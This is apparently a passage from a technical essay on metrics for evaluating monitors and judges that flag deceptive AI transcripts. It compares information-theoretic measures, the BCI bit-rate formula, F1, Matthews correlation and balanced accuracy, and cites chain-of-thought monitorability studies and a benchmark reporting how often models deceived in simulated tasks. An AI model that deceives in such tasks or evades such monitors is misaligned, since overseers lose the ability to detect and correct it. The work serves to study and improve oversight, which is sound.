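False alarms still have a large effect on C_ID. At the same base rate, a detector with a 10% false positive rate and a 10% miss rate has a C_ID of 0.14. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% raises C_ID to 0.31, while lowering the miss rate to 1% instead raises it only to 0.18. *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, a technical report on the same work by Gu, Fogla and colleagues, adds a formal proof that C_ID is more sensitive to the false positive rate than to the miss rate when the base rate is low. This agrees with Axelsson's conclusion that false alarms are the main limit on intrusion detection.

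However, the greater sensitivity applies per percentage point, and a strict threshold may have almost no false alarms left to remove. The worked example shows what happens to the share of uncertainty removed if one kind of error disappears entirely:

| | As it is | No false alarms | No misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 41% | 86% | 52% |
| Strict threshold | 39% | 44% | 94% |

A developer should therefore try to reduce false alarms at the loose threshold and look for missed deceptive transcripts at the strict one. The rule that false alarms matter most for rare targets is reliable only while there are many false alarms.

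Gu and colleagues calculate C_ID at each threshold and choose the threshold where it is highest. They did this for two detectors whose curves came from a 1998 evaluation organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, with 43 attacks in 660,000 events. The better detector reached its maximum C_ID of 0.456 when it caught 68% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.03%. The other reached its maximum of 0.240 when it caught 47% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

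They then tested real systems. One of them, PAYL, raises an alarm when the mix of bytes in a network packet differs too much from normal traffic. The researchers recorded about six hours of web traffic on their campus network, removed the known attacks, trained PAYL on one part and inserted attacks into the rest. As they lowered PAYL's threshold, it kept catching slightly more attacks, so they could not have chosen where to stop from the detection rate alone. C_ID, however, peaked at 0.033 and then fell. At the peak, PAYL caught 10.6% of attack packets with a false positive rate of about 0.07%.

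The comparison system, Snort, looks for known attack patterns. It caught 1.2% of the attack packets and had a false positive rate of less than one in a million. Its C_ID was 0.008, so Gu and colleagues concluded that PAYL performed better on these data. They note that one of their attack tools tries to evade Snort, which made the comparison rather unfair. The reported rates also imply that PAYL raises about 650 false alarms for each attack packet it catches, and Snort about six. Someone who has to read the alarms might well prefer Snort, but C_ID can't reflect that preference because it doesn't weigh errors by their consequences.

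Another test used PHAD, a detector that examines packet headers. PHAD caught so few attacks that C_ID rose almost in step with the detection rate, and Gu and colleagues accept that the score added nothing in that case.

The claim that rankings by C_ID are fairly stable when the base rate changes is weaker than it looks. It rests on four hypothetical detectors whose scores keep the same order at every base rate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10. But in five of the six pairs, one detector is at least as good as the other on both error rates, so it would have to rank higher. Only the sixth pair involves a trade-off between the error rates. The loose and strict thresholds also involve this trade-off, and their order reverses at a base rate of 0.6%, which is within the range that Gu and colleagues examined.

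### The choice of denominator

C_ID divides by the entropy of the property. Other researchers divide mutual information by the entropy of the flag, or by the joint entropy of property and flag, and some of them also call the result normalised mutual information. At a 1% base rate the choice matters more than the choice of threshold:

| Mutual information divided by | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
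|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the property | 41% | 39% |
| Entropy of the flag | 10% | 60% |
| Joint entropy | 9% | 31% |

At the loose threshold, the classifier raises so many alarms that its flags have four times the entropy of the property. Dividing by the flag's entropy gives the fraction of the variation in the flags that is due to deception, which is close to measuring what share of the alarms are correct. Gu and colleagues reject both alternatives because they barely respond to misses when attacks are rare. An evaluator who wants to know how much of her uncertainty about the property the flags remove should divide by the property's entropy, and anyone publishing a score should state which denominator they used.

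Even with this denominator, which puts every score between 0 and 1, scores aren't fully comparable across base rates. The loose threshold removes 62% of the uncertainty at a base rate of 50%, 41% at 1% and 30% at 0.1%. The score is also undefined when the property is present in every case or in none, because the entropy is then zero. Gu and colleagues define C_ID as 1 in those cases.

### Recovering the score from accuracy, precision and recall

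Evaluators often have to work from published figures instead of counts. Wang and Hu derived equations that relate the same normalised measure to accuracy, precision and recall. The equations show that, except in a few special cases, none of the three determines it alone. For example, when 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive (a base rate of 1%), three classifiers can each be 99% accurate but remove different amounts of uncertainty about which transcripts are deceptive. One that never flags anything removes none, one with 500 hits and 500 false alarms removes 32%, and one that catches all 1,000 deceptive transcripts but raises 1,000 false alarms removes 75%.

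Precision and recall together do determine the measure, provided that the reader knows the base rate. She first recovers the false positive rate,

FPR = base rate × TPR × (1 − precision) / ((1 − base rate) × precision),

and then continues as before. OpenAI's estimates for its chain-of-thought monitor, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%, show how much the missing base rate matters. If half the conversations in the test set were deceptive, the monitor removed 32% of the uncertainty about them. If 2% were, it removed 68%, because keeping the same precision with so few positives requires a far lower false positive rate.

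### A classifier that is always wrong

Reversing a classifier's verdicts doesn't change the mutual information, so a classifier that passes every deceptive transcript and flags every honest one has a normalised score of 1, the same as a perfect classifier.

Gu and colleagues set C_ID to 0 whenever the true positive rate is below the false positive rate. This prevents the error but also hides that a reversed classifier might be easy to repair. Hu, He and Yuan (2011), in *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications*, found a related fault in the 24 normalised measures they examined, which is that getting more cases right can lower the score. With a yes-or-no property, mutual information has this fault only when the true positive rate is below the false positive rate. An extra hit then brings the two rates closer, and when they are equal the flags carry no information.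 When the true positive rate is higher, more hits and fewer false alarms always raise mutual information. This guarantee does not extend to a judge that sorts transcripts into several categories, so its full table of verdicts needs checking.

Hu and colleagues also discuss a case, due to David MacKay, that shows an advantage of the measure. Some classifiers may answer "unsure", and accuracy has no obvious way to count that answer. MacKay imagined two classifiers that each judge 90 negative and 10 positive cases:

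| | Classifier D | Classifier E |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives called negative / positive / unsure | 74 / 6 / 10 | 78 / 6 / 6 |
| Positives called negative / positive / unsure | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 5 / 5 |
| Errors | 6 | 6 |
| Unsure | 11 | 11 |
| Mutual information | 0.275 bits | 0.250 bits |

D and E make the same number of errors and leave the same number of cases undecided. D is more informative because it identifies nine of the ten positives, while E identifies five. The same formula applies, with "unsure" as a third possible verdict. If a language-model judge returns 0 both for honest answers and for insufficient evidence, its scores don't distinguish between the two.

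### Scores for stated probabilities

In *Information-Based Evaluation Criterion for Classifier's Performance*, Kononenko and Bratko (1991) proposed an information score to prevent a completely uninformed classifier from scoring well merely because one class is common. The score applies to probabilistic predictions. A prediction that raises the probability of the true class above its base rate scores log₂ of the ratio between the two, and one that lowers it gets a negative score. If a probe assigns a deceptive transcript a 20% probability of deception at a base rate of 1%, it scores log₂(20), or 4.3 bits, even though it assigns honesty a higher probability. OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning results, reports the average score over all cases divided by the entropy of the classes as the *kb relative information score*.

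This score uses the probability that the classifier gave to the truth, so a reversed classifier loses points instead of getting full marks. The score also depends on the classifier's stated confidence, whereas mutual information depends only on how often verdicts and truth occur together. *The Evaluation of Predictive Learners* examines another measure of this type, I. J. Good's information reward, which depends both on how well the predictions separate the classes and on whether the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

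### Entropy-modulated accuracy

Percentages of correct verdicts are easier to understand than bits, and two measures convert bits back into a figure of that kind. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014), in *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*, start from perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy. It is the number of equally likely classes that would leave a person equally uncertain. Their entropy-modulated accuracy is

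EMA = 1 / 2^H(property | flag),

the chance of guessing correctly among the classes that effectively remain after the verdict. Their normalised information transfer factor is

NIT = 2^I(property; flag) / k,

where k is the number of classes. It compares the factor by which the classifier reduces perplexity with the largest reduction possible on balanced data.

Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno tested the measures on a contest in which ten teams used magnetic recordings of brain activity to work out which of five kinds of video a person was watching. Three kinds were short clips and two were long films. The winner had an accuracy of 68.0% and an EMA of 0.390. The team that came fourth, with an accuracy of 62.2%, had the highest EMA, 0.412. Its classifier often confused one kind of short clip with another but was better at separating short clips from long films. They argue that this team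 should have won because its classifier had captured more of the structure in the data. The contest's organisers had noticed the same pattern and still ranked the teams by accuracy, which is reasonable if the aim is to name the right video as often as possible.

The five classes in that contest were almost equally common. When a property is rare, both measures become hard to use:

| At a 1% base rate | EMA | NIT |
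|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 94.6% | 50.0% |
| Strict threshold | 96.6% | 51.1% |
| Loose threshold | 96.8% | 51.2% |
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 52.9% |

EMA has the same weakness as accuracy here, because a program that never flags anything scores 94.6%. For the loose threshold, EMA is also higher than the actual accuracy of 94.95%, although Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno describe it as a pessimistic estimate of accuracy. The NIT scores of a useless and a perfect classifier differ by only three percentage points. The two researchers acknowledge that no classifier can reach the top of the NIT scale on unbalanced data, and they recommend collecting balanced data or balancing it afterwards. That advice suits a contest, but an evaluator measuring how informative a monitor is in deployment has to keep the deployment base rate, and the share of entropy removed is easier for her to interpret.

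## Bit-rate formulas that start from accuracy

The four counts are enough to calculate mutual information exactly, but publications often give only an accuracy and the number of classes. A formula from research on brain-computer interfaces converts those two figures into bits:

bits per decision = log₂ N + P × log₂ P + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P) / (N − 1)),

where P is the accuracy and N is the number of classes. A brain-computer interface records brain activity and works out what its user wants to do, for example which letter to type. Wolpaw, Ramoser and colleagues (1998), in *EEG-based communication*, popularised the formula among researchers who build such devices, and Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, still describe it as the field's standard information metric.

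An evaluator could apply the formula to any safety classifier that gives a yes-or-no verdict, since N is then 2 and accuracy is the only other input. But when the property is rare, the result can be more than twenty times too high.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula gives mutual information, assuming that all N classes are equally common and that the classifier is equally accurate on every class, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong answers.

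The derivation starts from H(verdict) − H(verdict | class). Under these assumptions every verdict occurs equally often, so H(verdict) is log₂ N. For someone who knows the true class, the verdict is right with probability P and takes each of the N − 1 wrong values with probability (1 − P) / (N − 1). The entropy that remains is

−P × log₂ P − (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P) / (N − 1)),

and subtracting it from log₂ N gives the formula.

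The bit-rate formula was meant to compare tasks with different numbers of options. McFarland, Sarnacki and Wolpaw (2003), in *Brain–computer interface (BCI) operation*, trained eight people to steer a cursor towards a target by controlling the strength of their brain rhythms. Accuracy fell as the number of targets rose from two to five, but each hit conveyed more information. An accuracy of 95% with two targets gives 0.71 bits, and 70% with four targets gives 0.64. Four targets gave the highest bit rate for six of the eight users.

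Dividing the bits per decision by the time each decision takes gives an information transfer rate, usually in bits per minute. McFarland and colleagues used this rate to choose a cursor speed. With four targets, accuracy kept rising as they lengthened the cursor's movement from one second to four, but the average bit rate peaked at three seconds because longer trials meant fewer trials per minute.

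A rate is useful when delay or computing time limits how much a monitor can check. However, any error in the bits per decision carries over into the rate. At a 1% base rate, a monitor that reads 1,000 transcripts a minute at the loose threshold provides about 33 bits a minute, while the formula would give 711.

Multiplying by the number of decisions also assumes that the decisions are independent. Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013) object to this assumption for spelling devices in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, because one letter helps to predict the next. If deception in one step of an agent's run makes deception in the next more likely, those steps aren't independent either, and adding up the bits per step will usually overstate how much the monitor reveals about the run.

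### Testing the formula on two classes

With N = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − H(P), where P is accuracy and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. The result depends only on accuracy and increases with accuracy above 50%, so in that range it ranks classifiers in the same order as accuracy does.

At a 1% base rate, the program that never flags anything is 99% accurate and scores 0.92 bits, although its verdicts provide no information. The loose threshold scores 0.71 bits, but even a perfect classifier would provide only 0.081 bits. The strict threshold scores 0.95 bits, about thirty times the information it actually provides.

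On balanced data, the formula can instead underestimate the information a classifier provides. Suppose a classifier flags half of the deceptive transcripts and none of the honest ones. Its accuracy is 75%, for which the formula gives 0.19 bits, but the mutual information is 0.31 bits. A classifier that is right on 75% of each class has the same accuracy and does provide 0.19 bits. The first classifier provides more information because its flags are always correct. The formula gives both the same value because it depends only on accuracy.

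The formula has overstated information for real systems. Kronegg, Voloshynovskiy and Pun (2004), in *Brain-Computer Interface Model*, recalculated the bit rates of about thirty published results. One came from a two-class device, built by the Neil Squire Foundation, that detected imagined finger movements. The device was 98.9% accurate, so the formula gave 0.91 bits per trial, but a calculation from its full table of results gave 0.11. Another result from the same group fell from 0.43 to 0.26 bits. The paper doesn't explain these gaps, but unequal class frequencies must be involved, because the formula cannot overstate information when two classes are equally common.

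The two-class form is still in use. *Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) applies it to the share of pixels on which a user's drawing matches a target image, then multiplies the result by the number of pixels. If the target's lines covered 5% of the canvas, a blank canvas would match 95% of the pixels and score 0.71 bits per pixel, or more than 7,000 bits for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

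### Fano's inequality

A result named after the information theorist Robert Fano explains both errors. It limits how much uncertainty can remain after a verdict when the error rate is e:

H(property | flag) ≤ H(e) + e × log₂(N − 1).

With two classes, the last term is zero. Someone who has the verdict then needs to learn only whether it is wrong to know the property, so her uncertainty about the property equals her uncertainty about whether the verdict is wrong. That uncertainty is at most H(e), and it is smaller when flags and passes are wrong at different rates. At the loose threshold and a 1% base rate, the rates are very different, since about 85% of flags are wrong but only 0.1% of passes are.

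It follows that

I(property; flag) ≥ H(property) − H(e).

For two classes, the bit-rate formula is 1 − H(e), which is Fano's bound with the entropy of the property set to 1 bit. That value is correct for balanced data, so the formula then gives a lower bound, which is below the actual information when flags and passes differ in reliability. On unbalanced data, the formula exceeds Fano's bound by 1 − H(property), which is 0.03 bits at a base rate of 40%, 0.12 at 30%, 0.53 at 10% and 0.92 at 1%. The never-flag program's entire score comes from this excess.

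The difference between the formula and the true value therefore has two parts:

| | Formula | Correction for class frequencies | Correction for flags and passes differing in reliability | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag, 1% base rate | 0.92 | −0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Loose threshold, 1% | 0.71 | −0.92 | +0.24 | 0.03 |
| Strict threshold, 1% | 0.95 | −0.92 | +0.00 | 0.03 |
| Loose threshold, 50% | 0.62 | 0 | +0.00 | 0.62 |
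| Strict threshold, 50% | 0.19 | 0 | +0.12 | 0.31 |

The formula is accurate in only one row, where the classes are balanced and the error rates are fairly close, at 10% and 5%.

An evaluator who knows the base rate can avoid the overstatement by using H(property) − H(e). For the strict threshold at a 1% base rate, this gives 0.028 bits, close to the true 0.032. For the loose threshold it gives −0.21 bits, which is useless as a lower bound because mutual information is never negative. When the error rate is below one half and the property is the rarer class, the bound is positive only if the error rate is below the base rate, which is also the condition for beating the never-flag baseline. The bound therefore can't show that a classifier like the loose threshold provides any information.

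*A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker version of Fano's inequality to put an upper limit on the accuracy of any decoder. This version replaces H(e) with its maximum of 1 bit and divides by log₂(N − 1). The divisor is zero when there are two classes (N = 2), so this version cannot be used for flags.

Fu and colleagues also claim that the formula's bit rate cannot exceed the mutual information between the user's intention and the brain signal per unit of time. This is true when the classes are equally common, but they don't repeat that condition where they make the claim. The never-flag program is a counterexample at any base rate other than 50%. Elsewhere in the paper, they allow for unequal classes and take the accuracy of the best constant answer as the level a decoder has to beat.

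### Three definitions of the bit rate

Kronegg and colleagues compared Wolpaw's definition with two others. The oldest, which Farwell and Donchin introduced in 1988, is log₂ N. It assumes equally common classes and a classifier that makes no mistakes, so it gives an upper limit. In the drawing study, the same formula gives a maximum of 0.83 bits a second for a device with ten targets and four seconds per selection.

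Nykopp's 2001 definition is based on the full table of verdicts, so each class can have its own error rates and the verdicts can include "unsure". However, it uses the class frequencies that maximize the mutual information. The result is the channel capacity, the most information per use that a sender could transmit reliably by adapting to the channel.

Arslan and Sinha (2023), in *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs*, work out the two-class case. They write mutual information in terms of the class frequency and the two error rates, then find the frequency at which it peaks. For the loose threshold, the peak is at a base rate of 49%, and for the strict threshold it is at 40%. The definitions give very different scores to the same classifiers:

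| Bits per transcript at a 1% base rate | Never flag | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farwell and Donchin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wolpaw | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Nykopp, with the best class frequencies | 0 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Nykopp, with the actual class frequencies | 0 | 0.033 | 0.032 |

Capacity correctly gives the never-flag program zero, but it greatly overstates what the other two provide. It is the wrong quantity for a monitor because it assumes that deception occurs at the rate most favorable to the classifier, and nobody can set that rate. Hill, Häuser and Schalk (2014), in *A general method for assessing brain–computer interface performance and its limitations*, raise a related objection for brain-computer interfaces. Capacity assumes that messages can later be recoded and errors corrected, but they want to measure a device whose user can't recode the targets. Likewise,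 a deceptive model can't be expected to encode its deception in a form that helps the monitor.

Kronegg and colleagues recommend Nykopp's definition without the maximisation, which leaves ordinary mutual information. Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins agree, and call the maximisation "artificial" in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* (2013).

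### Critiques and corrections

Kronegg and colleagues list several ways in which real devices break the formula's assumptions. Letters are not equally common, some mental states are easier to recognise than others, errors tend to fall on similar classes, and some classifiers can decline to answer. Their main concern was that the formula gives too low a result when there are more than five classes. For a 36-symbol speller with 80% accuracy, it gives 3.42 bits, compared with 3.78 from Nykopp's definition. The researchers simulated the speller's errors because its developers had not published the full table. In their model, an error usually lands on a neighbouring symbol, which leaves less uncertainty than an error that could land anywhere.

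They also say that the two definitions agree when N = 2, because there is then only one wrong class. This is true in their model, where both classes are equally common and equally easy to recognise, but not for the two Neil Squire results in their table or for the strict threshold, whose error rates are very unequal.

Arslan and Sinha report that, on two datasets of responses to flickering lights, uneven errors affected the bit rate more than class frequencies did. For a rare property, class frequencies can matter more. In the worked example at a 1% base rate, correcting for class frequencies removes 0.92 bits, while correcting for uneven errors adds at most 0.24. Arslan and Sinha also describe a 2013 critique in which Yuan and colleagues list problems with the usual definition of bit rate, stress the importance of estimating accuracy and false alarm rates in live use, and propose a task-based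 online test.

Later researchers have tried to repair the formula without requiring the full table. Jayalath and colleagues replace the equal class frequencies with the actual ones but keep a single accuracy for all classes. For two classes with base rate b, their estimate becomes

H(q) − H(P), where q = b × P + (1 − b) × (1 − P).

Here P is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, and q is the share of transcripts that a classifier with equal error rates would flag. At a 1% base rate, the never-flag program gets zero, which is the correct value. The loose threshold gets 0.030 bits, close to the true 0.033. But the strict threshold gets 0.008 bits instead of 0.032, because the estimate replaces its error rates of 50% and 0.1% with about 25% for both.

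Their correction also accounts for messages that a device cannot handle. In their example, a user may want to say any of 1,000 equally likely words. One device recognises 50 of them perfectly, and another recognises all 1,000 with 50% accuracy. Wolpaw's formula gives the first device 5.64 bits and the second 3.98. Since the first device can express only 5% of the words, Jayalath and colleagues multiply its bits by 0.05, which leaves 0.28. If a monitor can read only some of a model's transcripts, its bit rate needs the same adjustment when the evaluator wants bits per transcript over all traffic.

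Hill and colleagues replace 1/N, the accuracy of guessing among equally likely classes, with a measured chance level P₀. Their information gain per trial is

P × log₂(P / P₀) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P) / (1 − P₀)),

with a minus sign in front when P is below P₀. If P₀ is 1/N and the classifier does no worse than chance, this is Wolpaw's formula. In their experiment, four people moved a cursor to catch falling drops, a task with no obvious value of N. The researchers estimated P₀ by simulating each trial 1,000 times with random cursor movements as large and smooth as the user's own.

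The closest equivalent for a monitor is a program that raises the same number of flags at random. At the loose threshold, such a program would be 93.3% accurate, compared with the classifier's 94.95%, which gives a gain of 0.0035 bits. At the strict threshold, the gain is 0.0059 bits. With this choice of P₀, the measure never exceeds mutual information, but here it captures only about a tenth of it at the loose threshold and a fifth at the strict one, because it depends only on whether each verdict is right. If P₀ were instead 99%, the accuracy of never flagging, the classifier would score −0.06 bits at the loose threshold.

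### When the simple formula is good enough

Thompson and colleagues make the best case for keeping Wolpaw's formula. For a speller with 36 symbols, a table of intended against selected symbols has 1,296 cells. The studies of such spellers that they reviewed measured performance from an average of 30 selections, so most cells would be empty. Estimating a separate accuracy for each symbol from so few data may introduce a larger error than assuming that all the accuracies are equal. They therefore recommend Wolpaw's formula when data are scarce, and mutual information when researchers expect some classes to be easier to recognise or much more common than others.

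This argument is much weaker for a yes-or-no safety classifier, whose table has only four cells. When positives are rare, the true positive rate can still be uncertain, but leaving it out of the calculation doesn't remove that uncertainty.

Thompson and colleagues also exclude the kind of device most like a safety monitor, which waits through long periods of inactivity, such as a brain-computer interface that a patient uses to ring a hospital call bell. They consider both the formula and mutual information inadequate for such devices, because the amount of information transmitted may not be what matters. For the call bell, they suggest curves that show how precision and recall, or the true and false positive rates, change with the threshold.

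If an evaluator has only a published accuracy and the test set was balanced, the formula gives a minimum for the information the classifier provided on that set, though not in deployment. If the test set was unbalanced and she knows its base rate, H(property) − H(e) gives a minimum whenever it is positive. Without the base rate, she can't safely convert accuracy into bits.

For a safety classifier, mutual information should be calculated from the full table, using the base rate of the population in question. Wolpaw's formula should be used only after checking that the classes are about equally common and the errors evenly spread. For a yes-or-no classifier, the formula saves no work, because the check requires the base rate and the two error rates, which already determine the mutual information exactly. The formula could save work in evaluating a judge that sorts transcripts into dozens of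 categories, if a balanced test set is too small to fill the table and there is good reason to expect similar error rates across categories.

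## How other common metrics respond to rare positives

Publications on safety classifiers rarely report results in bits. Most report F1, balanced accuracy, AUROC or another metric from machine learning or medicine, and these metrics can rank the same classifiers differently. At a 1% base rate, F1 is more than twice as high at the strict threshold as at the loose one, while Youden's J is much higher at the loose one.

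### Two opposite rankings from the same counts

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms),

so correct passes play no part in it. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary statistical correlation between property and flag when both are coded as 0 or 1:

MCC = (hits × correct passes − misses × false alarms) / √(flagged × unflagged × deceptive × honest),

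where the four terms under the root are numbers of transcripts. Cohen's kappa, which researchers often use to measure agreement between human annotators, compares accuracy with the accuracy c of a program that raises the same number of flags at random:

kappa = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c).

The other three metrics depend only on the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR), which is one minus the false positive rate (FPR). Balanced accuracy is the mean of TPR and TNR. Youden's J, also called informedness, is TPR − FPR. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so both metrics rank classifiers in the same order. The third metric, TPR × TNR, is the square of the geometric mean of TPR and TNR.

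| | Loose, 1% base rate | Strict, 1% base rate | Loose, 50% base rate | Strict, 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.750 | 0.925 | 0.750 |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| TPR × TNR | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 41% | 39% | 62% | 31% |

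Moving from the loose threshold to the strict one lowers the TPR by 40 percentage points and the FPR by 4.9. Youden's J gives a point of either rate the same weight, so it falls by 35.1 points. But in a set of 100,000 transcripts with a 1% base rate, one point of TPR is 10 transcripts and one point of FPR is 990. F1, the Matthews correlation and kappa depend on the numbers of transcripts, so in these metrics removing 4,851 false alarms easily outweighs losing 400 hits.

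*We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) recommends J and interprets it as the share of cases in which a classifier makes an informed decision instead of guessing. The loose threshold has the same error rates as a program that is given the correct labels for 85% of transcripts and flags a third of the rest at random. The strict threshold matches a program that is given the correct labels for half and randomly flags one in 500 of the rest. J equals the share of transcripts whose labels the program is given, regardless of how it guesses on the rest. But when deception is rare, nearly all the flags that come from guessing are false alarms.

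The Matthews correlation is the geometric mean of J and the difference between the probability of deception after a flag and after a pass. That difference is 15 percentage points at the loose threshold and 83 at the strict one.

Mutual information nearly ties at a 1% base rate because the loose threshold's wider reach makes up for its weaker flags.

Every ranking of the two thresholds that depends on the base rate reverses as the base rate rises, at about 5.7% for F1, 6.0% for kappa and 6.6% for the Matthews correlation. On a balanced test set, every metric in the table is higher at the loose threshold.

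Readers also need to know what a useless classifier would score. A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 0.02 at a 1% base rate but 0.67 on a balanced test set, the same as the strict threshold's score. Kappa and J are zero for any classifier that ignores its input. TPR × TNR is zero for a classifier that always gives the same answer, but 0.25 for one that tosses a coin.

### The dispute over the base rate

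Straube and Krell (2014) count dependence on the base rate as a fault in a metric. *How to evaluate an agent's behavior to infrequent events* reviews metrics for neuroscience experiments in which the important stimulus is rare. They want a metric to describe the agent making the decisions (a person, animal or program), not the data. Their example is an agent with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70% at every mix of stimuli. As the mix changes, the agent's accuracy, F1, Matthews correlation and mutual information all change, but its balanced accuracy stays the same. They consider balanced accuracy the most intuitive choice.

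They don't reject the other metrics. They suggest dividing mutual information by the entropy of the property before comparing results at different base rates. This helps only partly, because the normalised score still changes with the base rate.

In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz gives a formal test for whether a metric depends on how common a class is. The test is to multiply all the counts for one class by the same number, as if that class had become more common, and check whether the score changes. Balanced accuracy stays the same, but kappa, the Matthews correlation and the usual average of F1 over the classes can change. Opitz also proves that kappa and the Matthews correlation, in their general form for any number of classes, can move the wrong way when a classifier gets one more case right or wrong.

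The complaint matters in practice because base rates differ greatly even within one benchmark. *AgentDecept* put nine models through the same simulated office and shopping tasks. A language-model judge found deception in 24.8% of the decided runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% of those by GPT-6 Astra and none of those by Claude Opus 5. If a monitor had the loose threshold's error rates on every model's runs, its F1 would be 0.88 on Gemini's and 0.38 on Astra's. On Opus's it would be zero, because there would be nothing to detect. The score would be lower for Astra than for Gemini only because Astra was judged deceptive less often, but a reader might conclude that the monitor works badly on Astra.

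Anomaly detection researchers, by contrast, generally avoid balanced metrics because these "decouple evaluation from the operational class distribution", according to *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026). They keep metrics that depend on the base rate and ask readers to interpret each score in light of it. This takes care, because the base rate depends on the unit being counted. In MVTec, a dataset of industrial product photographs, 73% of the test images show a defect, but only 3.3% of the pixels belong to one. An F1 of 0.7 would therefore be impressive for classifying pixels, but worse than flagging everything for classifying images.

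A developer checking whether a monitor has become worse since last month needs a measure that stays fixed when only the traffic changes, but someone asking how much they can learn from today's flags needs one that changes with the traffic, such as mutual information.

Balanced accuracy also has a base rate built into it. Opitz shows that it equals the accuracy a classifier would have if all classes were equally common, so it favours the loose threshold for the same reason that a balanced test set does. Assuming equal classes can be a reasonable convention for comparing laboratories, but it's not neutral between misses and false alarms. (When a developer knows what each error costs, the costs should set the weights.)

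### Balanced accuracy for choosing judges

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, have a specific use in mind. Developers often run several models on the same prompts, use a language model as a judge to label the responses, and compare how often each model violates a policy. If the true share of violations is x, the judge reports

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x).

If the true shares for two models differ by Δx, the reported shares therefore differ by J × Δx. A judge with a J of 0.5 halves every true difference. Collot and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the judge with the highest J, which is also the one with the highest balanced accuracy.

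One of their examples compares two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 were violations. The last two rows are calculated from their counts:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 76% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 8% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Mutual information | 0.100 bits | 0.083 bits |

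Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, but judge A has higher balanced accuracy and mutual information. Neither judge is as accurate as a program that never reports a violation, which would be right 91.7% of the time.

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations. Each had three judges with random error rates and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. They used 800 labelled examples to choose a judge by each metric, then checked which judge ranked the models best from 200 responses per model. They chose the best judge 75.2% of the time with balanced accuracy, compared with 70.7% with the average of F1 over both classes, 67.5% with accuracy and 61.7% with F1.

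However, the argument from J leaves out the sampling noise in the reported shares. Suppose two models are deceptive in 1% and 1.5% of transcripts, and an evaluator samples 10,000 from each. At the loose threshold, the classifier flags about 5.85% and 6.28%. The gap of 0.43 percentage points is most of the true 0.5-point difference, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors. At the strict threshold, the classifier flags about 0.60% and 0.85%. This gap is only 0.25 points, but it is about 2.1 standard errors because far fewer false alarms add noise. The strict threshold is therefore more likely to show which model is more deceptive, even though its J is much lower.

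For small differences between models, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to J / √(q × (1 − q)), where q is the share of transcripts flagged. At a given base rate, this is proportional to the Matthews correlation. In another example from Collot and colleagues, the violation rate is 20%. One judge has a TPR of 25% and an FPR of 2.5%, and the other has a TPR of 20% and no false positives. The first has slightly higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 compared with 0.60, but the second has a signal-to-noise ratio about 16% higher and provides more information, 0.098 bits compared with 0.069.

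The simulation could not have revealed this problem for rare violations. It drew false positive rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so nine in ten simulated judges wrongly flagged more than a tenth of acceptable responses. It also did not include the Matthews correlation. Balanced accuracy is a sensible choice for the common violations and error-prone judges that the simulation mostly covered. The Matthews correlation at the expected base rate is better supported for choosing a judge to compare models on rare deception.

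### g-mean² for monitors of written reasoning

*Monitoring monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) introduced g-mean², a measure of how informative a model's chain of thought is to a monitor. It is based on the product of the true positive and true negative rates. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the metric works in experiments where researchers add a cue to a question, such as a remark that most colleagues believe a certain wrong answer. If the model's answer changes, a monitor that sees only the chain of thought should detect the cue's influence. The metric adjusts the true positive rate because some models would have given the suggested answer anyway, and it includes the true negative rates with and without the cue.

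Lewis-Lim and colleagues used g-mean² to test whether training models to reason more briefly makes them harder to monitor. On 150 medical questions with misleading cues, one Qwen model's score dropped from 0.87 to 0.62 under the tightest length limit. On a test of whether models tailor answers to a user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although chains of thought were up to 70% shorter.

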